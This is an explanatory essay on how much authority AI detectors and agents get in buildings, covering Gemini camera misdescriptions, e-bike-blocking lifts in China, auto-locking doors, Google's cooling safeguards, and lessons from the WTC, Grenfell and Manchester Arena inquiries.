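Google now uses its Gemini models to describe what its Nest home cameras record. In *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini*, the company promises that the cameras will go from recognising "a narrow set of specific things" to understanding more of what they see and hear. An owner who once received the message "animal detected" might now read that the dog is digging in the garden.

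A reviewer for The Verge tried the system at home for 72 hours and found the descriptions mostly accurate. Some of the exceptions matter for security. According to 9to5Google, The Verge found that Gemini described a shotgun in the homeowner's hands as a "garden tool" and would not mention a knife in its summary. Gemini also began calling the 9to5Google reviewer's leaf blower a rake halfway through the job. Android Authority quoted one user who complained that Gemini had reported a Toyota Corolla as a Tesla, and another who praised it for getting cars' makes and models right.

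In *Gemini in Google Home Keeps Mistaking My Dog for a Cat*, Julian Chokkattu describes telling Gemini that the household had a dog and no cat. Gemini accepted the correction but kept reporting a cat. Google replied that the features were still in early access and that it was investing in better identification, including for pets.

Mistaking the shotgun for a garden tool is the reverse of the Oviedo mistake, in which software took a clarinet for a gun. It is also harder to notice, because a gun alert prompts someone to look at the picture, while a description of a person with a garden tool gives the owner no reason to look. The mistake did no harm here because the camera only described the scene. It would matter much more if another program used the description to decide whether anyone should see the clip.

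That is the job of an *AI monitoring agent*, a system in which a model examines each alert and chooses a response, such as dismissing it, speaking through a loudspeaker or phoning a guard. An agent that can dismiss an alert before anyone has seen it is at level 5 on the scale of authority for that decision, even though dismissal looks like the mildest of these powers.

Suppose a building produces 1,000 alerts a week, two of them for real emergencies, and the agent dismisses 95 per cent of the false alerts and 5 per cent of the true ones. The guard then has about 52 alerts a week to check instead of 1,000. Over 20 weeks, the agent dismisses about 19,000 alerts, including two real emergencies. Its vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.99 per cent of its dismissals were correct. A manager who reviewed 500 of them at random would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding either emergency.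 A much better test would be to stage some emergencies and count how many reach the guard.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Deferring to a person could avoid some of these mistakes. In their smart-home test, Zhao and colleagues had three models vote on each of the 1,203 clips. All three agreed on 781 clips and were right about 91.2 per cent of them. They split on the other 422, and the majority was right about only 64 per cent of those. Following the majority every time produced 221 mistakes.

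Suppose the system uses the models' judgement on clips where they agree and passes the rest to a person who judges 90 per cent of them correctly. The person makes about 42 mistakes and the models about 69, so the total falls by half, to 111, but the person has to watch 35 per cent of the clips. Ninety per cent may be optimistic, because the annotators could not agree on some clips, though a resident who knows the people on camera might well do better than the annotators.

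Nobody would look again at the 69 clips that all three models got wrong. A novel situation may also raise no doubt. If the corridor clip looks much like the many pictures of people helping drunk friends home, all three models may agree on that explanation. If they did so for 80 of every 100 such clips, a person would see only the other 20, however good their judgement. The models would need some sign that the familiar explanation might not apply, and that sign may be outside the picture, such as a smell of gas.

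Current models tend to fall back on what is familiar. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues analysed, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and so missed the detail that had changed. Only 4 per cent of the wrong answers were noncommittal. Repeating the question would expose some mistakes, because the answers would vary, but about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong every time.

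*TRAPSBench* (2026) tests whether models hold back when they should. In one of its settings, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort held back in 3.9 per cent of the cases that called for it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.3 per cent. In another setting, the figures were 19.3 and 66.2 per cent, so the way a building sets up its model could make a large difference. The paper argues that the models encode this restraint internally but fail to express it. If so, engineers might be able to detect a model's uncertainty from its internal workings even when its answer sounds certain.

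An anomaly detector measures how unfamiliar a scene looks, so in principle it could also decide when a language model should defer to a person. But with a detector like Rashidi's, the person would have to look at most of the harmless footage too.

### Whether context justifies more authority

The best argument for giving these models more authority is that they can consider circumstances that older detectors cannot. Staff at the school in Oviedo could have told a vision-language model about the dress-up day in one sentence, but a fixed-list gun detector cannot use that information. *Cog-VADU* (2026), which proposes a way to use language models on surveillance video, also attributes the unreliability of existing anomaly detectors in real surveillance to a lack of context.

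Many of the models' reasoning errors in the smart-home test came from missing context, such as who the people on camera were. A dog jumping at a person might be playing with its owner or fighting off an intruder. Zhao and colleagues suggest that recognising familiar faces might help. In a block of flats, that would mean keeping a record of residents' faces, and perhaps of their visitors and illnesses. Some residents would reasonably prefer false alerts to having such records kept.

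Context can also mislead. A note about dress-up day would make a model less likely to report a clarinet, but also less likely to report a real rifle carried by someone in costume. A model's ability to consider a costume is also hard to separate from its ability to consider a neighbourhood or a headscarf. Jain and colleagues did not expect the neighbourhood effect they found, and a company that tested only for skin-tone bias would have missed it. Guey and colleagues found the largest effects in ambiguous cases, where a building's operator would most want a model to use context.

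How much these errors matter depends on what the building does after an alert. At GPT-5.4's error rate on the home clips, a building with 100 cameras that each record 20 harmless clips a day would get about 316 false alerts a day. A guard could check them all in just under an hour at ten seconds each, which may be acceptable, but sending the police to every one would be absurd.

The possible explanations for the corridor scene also call for opposite responses. Locking the front door might stop an abduction, but it could kill someone whose neighbour is carrying them away from a gas leak. Even if a model judged an abduction to be nine times as likely as a rescue, it would have a poor case for locking the door on its own, but a much better one for switching on the lights, calling the guard and asking through the intercom whether anyone needs help. The guard might learn more from the answer than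 from any description of the picture.

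## Lifts, doors and cooling plant that act without asking

When software switches on a light or calls a guard, a person still decides what to do next. Some buildings give software more direct control. In many Chinese blocks of flats, a camera detection alone can stop a lift from leaving the floor. Several companies sell gun detectors that can lock doors, and in 2018 Google let software run the cooling in some of its data centres.

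### Lifts that stop for electric bicycles

China has about 350 million electric bicycles, and their batteries can catch fire. Fire services received reports of 21,000 e-bike fires in 2023, 17.4 per cent more than in 2022, according to Caixin Global's *Used car batteries flow into the electric bicycle market* (2024). About 80 per cent of the fires started during charging, and more than half of those started at night, according to Sixth Tone's *15 dead in Nanjing apartment fire, electric bikes under scanner*. The danger is therefore greatest when someone takes a bicycle up to a flat and charges it while they sleep.

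Taking an e-bike up in a lift can also be dangerous. In 2021, an e-bike exploded in a lift in Chengdu and injured four adults and a five-month-old baby. Most property managers had already banned e-bikes from lifts or from whole buildings, but some community workers told Global Times that they had no power to make residents obey. A lift that will not move with an e-bike inside enforces the ban for them.

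On one estate in Shanghai's Yangpu district, pushing an e-bike into a lift sets off an alarm, and the doors will not close and the floor buttons do not work until the resident takes it out, according to Xinmin Weekly (2022). Shine's *Detection system keeps e-bikes out of elevators* describes another Shanghai estate that uses a weight sensor as well as a camera. Nantong's fire department has connected e-bike detection software to cameras in 52,000 lifts, according to The Nanjinger's *Are E-Bike Fires in Homes a thing of the Past*. All of these lifts are at level 5 on the scale of authority.

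The China Elevator Association's industry standard *The application of artificial intelligence technology in elevators, escalators and moving walks* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, suggests ways to connect the software to a lift. A relay can connect it to the door-open button or to the light curtain, the row of beams that reopens the doors when something is in the way. With either connection, the software can only open the doors or keep them open. The standard also allows a connection to the lift's main controls, which could give the software more control over the lift.

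### Errors in the lift

In *An efficient improved YOLOv10 algorithm for detecting electric bikes in elevators*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on 914 pictures. It found 81.5 per cent of the e-bikes, and 92.3 per cent of its detections were correct. Passengers often block the view of a bicycle, and changes in lighting or background can cause the software to detect one that isn't there. No operator seems to have published error rates from lifts in daily use.

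The precision in a real lift could be much lower. The sample pictures in the paper all show e-bikes, while most lift journeys involve none. Suppose a lift carries 300 loads a day, one of which includes an e-bike, and the software detects 81.5 per cent of e-bikes but wrongly stops one harmless load in 1,000. About 73 per cent of its stops would then be correct. If most residents left their e-bikes outside and only one a month tried the lift, that share would fall to about 8 per cent, because the lift would still make about nine needless stops a month. With the same traffic and error rate, Nantong's 52,000 lifts would make about 15,600 needless stops a day.

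The industry standard calls for at least 95 per cent precision and detection of at least 95 per cent of e-bikes. But in its acceptance test, someone takes an e-bike into the lift 20 times. Because the test includes no prams, wheelchairs or ordinary bicycles, it cannot produce a false alert, and the measured precision will be 100 per cent if the detector responds at all. No more than 10 per cent of the e-bike may be hidden from the camera. Twenty trials are also too few to test reliably for missed e-bikes. A detector that catches only 90 per cent of them would have a 39 per cent chance of passing.

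Shine reports that prams and wheelchairs do not affect the system on the estate it describes, but cites no test. If the software did mistake one resident's wheelchair for an e-bike, it might do so every day, and the resident could not leave the wheelchair behind to use the lift.

In February 2023, an estate in Shanghai's Fengxian district set its lifts to work only for people whose faces it had registered. Xinmin Evening News (2023) reported that one man who lived above the tenth floor could not get home and called the police, who had to find a guard whose face would start the lift. Officers told him the same thing had happened to many others that evening. The software was doing what the managers had asked, but stranded residents could not overrule it.

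A stopped lift can also delay an ambulance crew. Technical Safety BC's *Elevator Door Jammed During Medical Emergency* (2025) describes a lift door in West Vancouver, Canada, that jammed while a crew was loading a patient with a serious heart attack. Worn parts and attempts to hold the door open caused the jam. No AI was involved, but a detector that misidentified a wheeled stretcher as an e-bike could cause a similar delay.

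### Whether the lifts have prevented fires

Nobody seems to have measured how many fires the lifts have prevented. Some buildings in Beijing and Shanghai had used lift cameras since 2021, yet fire services across China received reports of 3,777 e-bike fires in the first quarter of 2024, 35.9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global. This does not show that the cameras failed, because the number of e-bikes was growing quickly and most lifts may not have had cameras. A later fall would be just as hard to credit to the lifts, because in July 2025 the government announced stricter oversight of how companies make and sell e-bikes, and plans to replace outdated ones, as Xinhua's *China releases new e-bike safety standards enforcement guidelines* (2025) reports. Comparing similar estates with and without the cameras would be more informative than national totals.

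The cameras also cannot prevent fires in bicycles that never enter a lift. In February 2024, a fire in a Nanjing tower block killed 15 people and injured 44. It started on the ground floor, where residents parked their e-bikes, according to Shine's *The rising popularity of electric bicycles triggers public fire alarm*. Keeping bicycles out of lifts could increase this danger if residents have nowhere else to park them.

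Residents can also detach the battery and carry it upstairs. The industry standard treats this as a separate event and sets a minimum detection rate of only 90 per cent for batteries. Cheap outdoor charging gives people less reason to do so. Shine's *Tackling the vexing problems of charging e-bikes at home* reports that it costs about 1 yuan (16 US cents) a time at one Shanghai complex.

Li's *Benches installed in elevators in SW China to keep electric scooters out* reports that managers of an estate in Chengdu tried a simpler method, putting wooden benches in 19 lifts. The benches don't give false alerts, but they take up space that a wheelchair or stretcher may need.

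### Doors that lock themselves

In Nantong, the lift shuts down if someone tampers with the camera. The industry standard, by contrast, requires that a failure of the monitoring system not disturb the lift. Designers of electric door locks must make a similar choice about what happens when the power fails.

A *fail-safe* lock, such as a magnet that holds the door shut, needs electricity to stay locked, so it opens in a power cut. A *fail-secure* lock needs electricity to unlock, so it stays locked. Fail-safe locks suit a fire, when people have to get out quickly, but fail-secure locks suit an attack, when staff want to keep someone out. Many doors avoid part of this conflict by combining a fail-secure lock on the outside with an inside handle that always works.

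The handle lets people leave, but it doesn't help a pupil locked out of a classroom or a police officer without a key. Magnetic locks can let an attacker in, because in many buildings the fire alarm releases them and the attacker can set it off.

Which doors to lock also depends on where the danger is. *Lockdown Procedures and AI*, a guide from the security company Ambient.ai, distinguishes a lockdown, in which people hide from a threat inside, from a lockout, in which the outer doors lock against a threat outside. If a gunman is already in the corridor, locking the outer doors doesn't protect the people in the classrooms and may slow the police.

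Some products can lock doors without anyone's approval. Virtual eForce, an American company, makes a gun detector that customers can program to lock all of a building's perimeter doors, according to Communications of the ACM. The detector can detect only guns in plain sight. CoSN's *Cyber and Physical Security Systems* (2025), guidance for school technology staff, also describes a system that could lock every entry point when a camera detects a weapon.

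Other products are advertised as automatic lockdown but keep a person in the process. Cobalt AI has an operator confirm every detection before any doors lock, and says umbrellas, phone cases and tools could otherwise cause a false lockdown. Avigilon's *Prevent gun violence with automated lockdown* describes a system that links Omnilert's detector to door locks, with a person verifying suspected guns. Both systems are at level 3. Bosch's *How AI gun detection can help ensure safety and security* describes both human verification and automatic locking, so that system's level of authority could depend on how the customer sets it up.

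Brivo's *Video Surveillance* is harder to classify because the company advertises that a brandished gun "automatically triggers lockdowns" but also writes of turning "a verified alert" into a lockdown. A school would need to know whether alerts are verified before the doors lock. The invented school in the first section would have about three lockdowns a week if its doors locked on every unverified alert, and about one a year if a reviewer checked alerts first.

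Automatic doors that only open have caused much less concern, although they make many mistakes. *Toward Smart Doors* (2022) notes that camera-operated doors can open for someone who is only walking past. This wastes a little heat, and the door soon closes again. But an intruder who gains control of any system that can move a building's doors can misuse it.

### Google's cooling plant

Google's software also acted without approval, but within much tighter limits. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to save energy in data centres. Data Centre Magazine (2026) credits the work begun that year with cutting cooling energy by 40 per cent. Operators had to check and carry out each recommendation themselves, and they told the developers that this took too much effort, so the company let a new version control the cooling directly.

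*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes software that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the software collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the software chose the combination that should use the least energy within its safety limits.

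Google used eight safeguards, which acted at different stages:

| Stage | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Before an action | The software rejected any action it was unsure about. It checked the rest against limits set by the operators, and the local control system then checked them against its own. |
| While the software was in control | The system constantly monitored the plant for breaches of the limits, and kept the plant in contact with the software in the cloud. |
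| If something went wrong | The plant switched to a neutral state, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes. Ordinary control rules were ready to take over, and operators could override the software at any time. |

Google also limited the software to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety. Even so, the gain in cooling efficiency over the plant's earlier performance rose from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months. These are the company's own figures, and Gamble and Gao do not report how often the safeguards were triggered.

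Rejecting uncertain actions worked well here because the cooling software had billions of others to choose from, and the ordinary controls could run the plant adequately if the software had to hand over control. A gun detector has no comparable fallback, since doing nothing may be the worst response if the gun is real. The cooling software could also learn from its mistakes quickly, because thermometers and power meters measured the effect of each action. A school might get no useful feedback on its automatic locks for years, apart from false lockdowns.

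### Autonomy in occupied buildings

Some companies now promise much broader autonomy in occupied buildings. Siemens' *Human-centric autonomous buildings* describes AI agents "acting with minimal intervention" and systems that find and fix their own faults. Siemens presents this as the step after the "smart building", in which AI only recommends actions. But it also says staff will spend their time "validating insights" and tailoring solutions, which sounds closer to the earlier stage.

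Siemens gives no figures for how often its software acts alone and no list of what it may do without approval. A buyer would need both to judge a claim that autonomy allows a smaller staff. The automation in the Chinese lifts is less ambitious, but it clearly acts unattended in occupied buildings on a large scale.

Google's safeguards would also need different limits in an occupied building. Servers can be kept within a known temperature range, but people differ in how much heat or cold they can stand. Office workers will complain if their room is too cold, while a frail care-home resident may be asleep or unable to call anyone. Operators would have to set the limits for the most vulnerable person in the room.

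### Time, reversal and who bears the error

The three kinds of equipment differ in how much a person's approval would cost and how much harm a mistake could do.

| System | Time for a person to check | Undoing a mistake | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift that stops for e-bikes | Often hours, since most fires start during charging | Easy if someone can release the lift | Passengers, perhaps the same ones every day |
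| Doors that lock on a gun alert | Seconds | The locks reopen, but harm to anyone shut out may be permanent | Pupils, staff and visitors |
| Data-centre cooling | Usually minutes | The next adjustment, or a return to ordinary controls | Mainly the company that runs the plant |

Speed is a poor reason to let the lift act without human approval. An e-bike can explode on the way up, as one did in Chengdu, but there would usually be time for someone to check the camera image and knock on the resident's door before bedtime. Managers want the lift to act because their staff cannot enforce the e-bike ban. Speed matters far more for doors during an attack, but ZeroEyes says its human check can take only a few seconds, so skipping it would gain little.

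Google had good reason to pay for eight safeguards, because it would bear much of the cost of an overheated data centre. Lift passengers bear the consequences of software they did not choose. The China Elevator Association advises manufacturers, software suppliers, maintenance firms and building operators to agree in advance who is responsible for what, but it does not list residents among them.

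Residents could at least have a way to reach someone who can release the lift. The lifts in Yangpu already alert property and maintenance staff when a person has been inside for more than 90 seconds. Those staff could look at the picture and let a passenger with a wheelchair or a pram go up.

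## Emergencies in which people held the decision

Giving people the power to release a lift or unlock a door helps only if they use it well. Official inquiries have reconstructed, almost minute by minute, how people responded to emergencies at the South Tower of the World Trade Center in 2001, and at Grenfell Tower in London and Manchester Arena in 2017. People made all the important decisions, and several were poor. A detector should be compared with what these people did, since an ideal guard is seldom available.

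### The South Tower, 2001

At 8.46am on 11 September 2001, a hijacked airliner hit the North Tower. NIST, the US standards institute, estimated that about 8,500 people were in the South Tower next door. Three minutes after the impact, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Heroism and Horror*, the official at the South Tower's fire desk followed procedure and told a colleague that any evacuation order would have to wait for "the boss from the Fire Department or somebody".

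At about the same time, an announcer told people that the incident was in the other building, that theirs was safe, and that they should stay in or return to their offices. Brian Clark, who worked on the 84th floor, recalled in American RadioWorks' *The Response on the Ground* that the announcer invited people already leaving to take the lifts back up. Many stayed or turned round. In the lobby, security staff sent a group of 20 back upstairs.

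The procedure called for the official to say where the incident was. The Commission found no written basis for the rest of the announcement and no sign that anyone had ordered it. The official believed to have made it died when the tower collapsed, so nobody knows the reason. American RadioWorks suggests that the official may have feared falling debris or remembered a 1993 bombing, after which many people were hurt while evacuating. Both were reasonable worries, although the South Tower's stairs were still undamaged at the time of the 2001 announcement.

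By 8.57, fire chiefs in the North Tower's lobby had seen enough damage to ask building staff and a police officer to clear the South Tower as well. They thought the first plane had made the whole complex unsafe. They did not expect a second, which one chief called "beyond our consciousness". The Commission could not establish whether their request reached the fire desk. At 9.00 a police commander ordered everyone out, but over a radio channel the fire desk could not hear. Just after 9.02, less than a minute before the second plane hit, an announcement told people they could begin to leave if conditions warranted it.

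Security officials at the bank Morgan Stanley, which occupied more than 20 floors of the South Tower, had decided to evacuate without waiting. Most accounts credit Rick Rescorla, the bank's vice president of security and a Vietnam veteran. The 9/11 Memorial & Museum's *Recognizing War Hero Who Led WTC Survivors to Safety on 9/11* commemorates him. Small Wars Journal's *9/11, LZ X-Ray, LZ Albany and Rick Rescorla* describes how he ordered staff out floor by floor despite the instruction to stay. The staff were about halfway down when the second plane hit. Rescorla later went back in to look for others and died there.

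Small Wars Journal states that all but six of the firm's 2,700 employees survived. Some of them would probably have survived without the early order, because the firm's floors were below the ones the plane hit and people there had 56 minutes to get out before the tower fell. How much Rescorla's drills helped is also uncertain. Firehouse's *Vietnam Veteran's Drills Saved Thousands at WTC on 9/11* reports that he held regular escape drills because he thought another attack was likely. But *Staff Statement 14* says the Commission's staff knew of no tenant whose employees had practised walking down the stairs and out of the building.

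Rescorla's decision to leave would have been good even if the second plane had never hit. A damaged, burning skyscraper stood next door, and leaving would have meant a lost morning's work for the firm and perhaps a few injuries on the stairs. Rescorla and the fire chiefs only had to doubt that the danger would stay in one building, not foresee what would happen next.

### Grenfell Tower, 2017

Fire services in Britain generally advise people in tower blocks to stay in their flats when a fire starts elsewhere in the building. This advice, known as *stay put*, assumes that fire-resistant walls, floors and doors will hold a fire inside one flat until firefighters put it out. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) explains that designers relied on this so heavily that such blocks normally have no general fire alarm. London's fire commissioner, Dany Cotton, said the advice had been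 right in virtually all of more than 5,000 high-rise fires over five years, Newstalk reported.

A refurbishment completed in 2016 covered Grenfell's concrete walls with panels that contained polyethylene, a highly combustible plastic. On 14 June 2017, a faulty fridge-freezer started a fire in a fourth-floor kitchen, and the flames reached the panels.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00.54 | A resident reports the kitchen fire |
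| 01.09 | Fire breaks out into the cladding and climbs the east side |
| 01.27 | Fire reaches the roof |
| 01.30 | A caller on the 22nd floor reports fire entering a flat |
| 01.50 | 168 of the 297 people in the tower have left |
| 02.35 | The control room decides to tell callers to leave |
| 02.47 | The commander at the scene withdraws the stay-put advice |

The inquiry found that commanders could and should have ordered an evacuation between 01.30 and 01.50, and that this would probably have saved lives. Of the 129 people still inside at 01.50, 59 got out later and 70 did not. The stairs began to fill with smoke at about that time, and by 02.20 the smoke was a threat to life. Evacuation therefore became more dangerous while commanders waited for more certainty.

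Commanders could see the flames on the outside of the building, but they had no pictures from the police helicopter and no systematic reports of what callers were saying. Early on, control room staff told some callers that the fire was still on the fourth floor when it had already reached the top. Command changed hands six times in the first two hours, according to FireRescue1, and at one point two officers each believed they were in charge.

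Even so, the flames alone were strong evidence. Suppose the fire barriers between flats fail badly in one high-rise fire in 5,000, and that flames climb the outside in all of those fires but in only one in 1,000 of the others. Seeing such flames would raise the chance of such a failure from 0.02 per cent to about 17 per cent. By the rule in the first section, evacuation would be the better choice if wrongly keeping people inside was more than five times as harmful as wrongly sending them down the stairs. Few people would dispute that this was so at 01.30, when the stairs were still fairly clear.

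The Grenfell Tower inquiry concluded that the early commanders seemed unable to imagine that the barriers could generally fail or that a mass evacuation could be needed. Inside Housing reported that the inquiry also described the brigade as reluctant to believe that a building could break the building regulations. Apps's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 54* quotes a description of "stay put" as an article of faith "so powerful that to depart from it was unthinkable".

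Yet the written rules allowed for an evacuation. National guidance required fire services to plan for fires that made stay put untenable, and the brigade's own policy mentioned that an evacuation might be necessary. But the brigade had no evacuation plan for Grenfell, and it had not trained commanders to recognise when an evacuation was needed or to carry one out.

The brigade also knew more about this kind of fire than the commanders did. In 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, another London block, had spread between floors and killed six people. Some senior officers knew about cladding fires abroad, but nobody had taught the commanders about them.

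Andrew Roe, the assistant commissioner who finally withdrew the stay-put advice, had taken command only three minutes earlier. A newcomer may find it easier to drop a plan than the people who have been carrying it out, though Roe also had far more evidence than the first commander. Telling residents was still difficult. Inside Housing's *Stay put failed almost 90 minutes before Grenfell residents told to leave* reports that Barbara Lane, an expert witness to the inquiry, warned about this and pointed out that the tower had no fire alarm panel.

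### Manchester Arena, 2017

Three weeks before the Grenfell fire, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the end of a concert at Manchester Arena. The bomb went off in the City Room, a public foyer outside one of the arena's exits, where parents were waiting for their children. The attack later led to a UK law on security at public venues.

The Manchester Arena bomber spent nearly an hour hiding on a raised area of the foyer, wearing too many clothes for a warm evening and carrying a backpack that weighed more than 30kg. The Manchester Arena Inquiry's *Security for the Arena* (2021) does not blame the staff who had only walked past him earlier, because heavy bags are common in a railway station. But several members of the public thought he looked out of place. One of them, Christopher Wild, asked him what was in the bag, got no meaningful answer and feared that it was a bomb.

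At 22.15, 16 minutes before the explosion, Wild reported his concern to Mohammed Agha, who worked for the arena's security contractor, Showsec. Wild felt "fobbed off" by Agha. Agha had no radio but knew that he should tell a supervisor or a colleague who had one, and a supervisor was less than 30 metres away. The inquiry accepted that Agha made some effort to attract the supervisor's attention but judged it inadequate.

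About seven minutes later, Agha told Kyle Lawler, a passing colleague with a radio. Lawler thought something was wrong, but he was afraid of being called a racist and of getting into trouble if he was mistaken. He tried the radio, could not get through because the channel was busy, and left the foyer without telling anyone else. Other witnesses said staff rarely had to wait more than a couple of minutes for a free channel.

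The people with the power to act therefore heard nothing. Miriam Stone, the event manager, told the inquiry that she could have closed the exit doors within minutes and sent the audience out another way. The inquiry thought this would very likely have taken less than ten minutes, including a check on the man with the bag. A prompt report from Agha would have left enough time, and so, probably, would one from Lawler at 22.23. Eleven of those who died came through the arena doors after 22.30. The inquiry accepted that the bomber might have set off the bomb when challenged, but thought fewer people would probably have died.

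The Independent counted five missed opportunities in the inquiry's findings, and a possible sixth. At least one police officer should have been in the foyer from 22.00, but none was there. Wild said he would have gone to an officer rather than to Agha. A Showsec supervisor walked through the foyer shortly before the concert ended but, following Showsec's training, did not go up to the raised area because it was not an exit route.

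This danger was familiar, unlike the second plane or the burning cladding. Wild had guessed it correctly, and the reporting procedure would probably have worked if Agha and Lawler had carried it through.

### What a detector could have added

Nobody tested a detector in any of these buildings, so its likely effect is a matter of inference.

Monitoring software might have helped most at Manchester, but only with better cameras, because the existing ones did not cover the bomber's hiding place. With a camera there, the software could have alerted the control room directly that someone with a large bag had been sitting in the same spot for half an hour, without depending on Agha or a busy radio channel.

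Nearly all such alerts would be about harmless people. If ten people with large bags waited that long at each of 100 events a year, and a bomber came once in 50 years, one alert in 50,000 would concern a bomber. Closing the exits each time would be absurd, but sending someone to ask each person a question would take only about 33 hours a year, at two minutes per person. The software could not have replaced that question, because the man's failure to answer was one of the strongest signs that something was wrong. An alert might also have made it easier for Lawler to act, because a machine would have picked the man out first. That would not help visitors whom a biased detector kept picking out.

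At Grenfell, a heat sensor on the outside wall could have reported the cladding fire at about 01.09, five minutes before firefighters entered the kitchen. But the commanders could soon see the flames, so another alert might have changed little. A display of emergency calls by floor would probably have been more useful, because no single operator knew how many parts of the tower the smoke had reached. Neither tool could have shown whether a particular family was safer in its flat or on the stairs.

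Smoke detectors in the South Tower would have correctly shown no fire before the second plane hit, and no sensor in either tower could have predicted that plane. Accurate alarms could even make a response too narrow. The official at the North Tower's fire desk followed procedure and at first addressed only the floors where alarms had gone off, and did not learn for about ten minutes that an airliner had hit the building. A reliable link from the fire chiefs to the South Tower's loudspeakers would have helped more than sensors, since it could have given people six extra minutes to leave.

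Equipment can also fail during the emergency in which it is needed. At about 9.30 someone sent an order to unlock every door controlled by the complex's security computers, including the doors to the roofs. The crash had damaged the software, so the doors stayed locked.

### Whether people handle novelty better than software

The cases of Rescorla and the fire chiefs show at most that some people handle novelty well. The chiefs saw that a fire in one tower had made the other unsafe, but other people in the same emergencies had much the same evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. Although current AI models tend to fall back on familiar explanations, these cases don't show that people in general handle novelty better than software.

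People's main advantage over an AI may be that they differ from one another. Many workers in the South Tower left before anyone told them to, and some fire wardens advised their colleagues to go, so one bad announcement did not keep everyone inside. If the same software had controlled every door and loudspeaker, one bad judgement could have affected the whole building. This advantage shrinks when people have the same training, as at Grenfell, where one commander after another kept the stay-put advice.

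Inquiries also give a skewed sample of human judgement, because governments set them up after disasters. They don't cover cases where a security chief evacuated 20 floors unnecessarily, or count the people who ignored good stay-put advice in other fires and came to harm on the stairs. They therefore cannot be used to calculate a human error rate to compare with a detector's.

Improvising can also make things worse. The assurance that the South Tower was safe was improvised. Some emergency operators also departed from their instructions that morning. Several told callers to leave if they could, which was good advice for anyone with a clear way down, but others told callers they could break windows, which can let in smoke and feed a fire.

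### Whether people with procedures fail like software

A sceptic could reply that people who follow procedures fail in the same way as software, by applying a rule when the assumption behind it no longer holds. Grenfell fits this description well, and so do many of the emergency calls from the World Trade Center. Operators gave callers the standard advice for a fire in a tall building, which was to stay low, stay where they were and wait for help. They gave it even to people above the impact in the South Tower, where one staircase may have been passable. Nobody had told the operators about the staircase, or that fire chiefs wanted everyone out.

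Rigid rules explain the other two failures less well. The South Tower's official followed the procedure by waiting, but the most harmful part of the announcement had no basis in that procedure. At Manchester, staff did not follow a sensible procedure far enough. A company that blamed all three disasters on rigid rules might give its staff more freedom when some of them instead needed better training or a working radio.

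Even at Grenfell, people could change their minds without being reprogrammed, and the control room changed its advice 12 minutes before the commander did. A program that told residents to stay put whenever a fire started in one flat would have kept giving that advice all night. Its designers could have given it a condition to check, such as whether the fire was still in one flat. Software might then abandon the rule sooner than a commander committed to it would. But the designers would have needed to imagine that the barriers might fail, and the people who decided that tower blocks needed no general alarm had thought this very unlikely.

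### Permission to depart from the procedure

Rescorla could order the bank's staff to leave without waiting for the fire desk. The official at that desk was waiting for someone more senior, and Lawler was afraid of being punished for a mistake. The second plane came less than 17 minutes after the first, which left little time to find out who was allowed to decide. Staff need to know beforehand when they may depart from a procedure, and that their employer will support them if they do so for good reason.

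The Grenfell commanders had formal permission to abandon the usual plan, but that was not enough. They also needed to know which signs should make them do so and what plan to use instead. A rule could have required them to consider evacuation as soon as fire appeared on the outside several floors above the flat where it began. The inquiry also recommended equipment that would let firefighters send an evacuation signal to people in all or part of a tall building.

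Staff should have more freedom to make a decision when a mistake would do less harm. At Kenwood High School, a principal who reported a cancelled alert set off an armed response against four teenagers. Wrongly closing one exit at an arena would mostly cause a few minutes of queuing, provided the other exits were open. An arena could therefore let any member of staff stop people using an exit while a supervisor checks a suspicious bag, and promise that nobody will get into trouble if the bag turns out to be harmless.

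## How well staff check what a machine flags

At Manchester Arena, Kyle Lawler had to decide for himself whether a stranger looked dangerous, and fear of making a mistake held him back. A guard who checks a detector's alerts only has to agree or disagree, because the software has already singled somebody out. Companies that sell gun detection and facial recognition rely on this check to catch the software's mistakes. Psychologists have studied similar work since the 1940s and found that people sometimes dismiss real dangers and sometimes accept a machine's wrong answer, mostly for reasons other than laziness.

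### Long watches and rare targets

During the Second World War, radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced this in experiments published in 1948. Servicemen watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each half hour after that.

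Researchers call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, explain that it can occur because people become worse at telling a signal from its background, or because they want more evidence before they respond. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes research that attributes much of the decline to wanting more evidence and to declining motivation. A guard late in a shift may therefore see a knife as clearly as before but be slower to identify it as one.

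The decline is less certain in real jobs. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that only four of 608 earlier publications on the subject studied it in real work. In one, radar operators got worse after 30 minutes when looking for submarines and after 45 when looking for aircraft. In another, 16 radar operators did not get worse. The paper's own data cover 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women. Their accuracy improved as a session went on, because they raised fewer false alarms while finding about the same share of cancers. Mammogram readers are highly trained and can set their own pace, so a guard watching live screens might not do as well.

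The evidence that people miss rare things is stronger. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became much readier to answer that nothing was there, although their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be somewhat too high.

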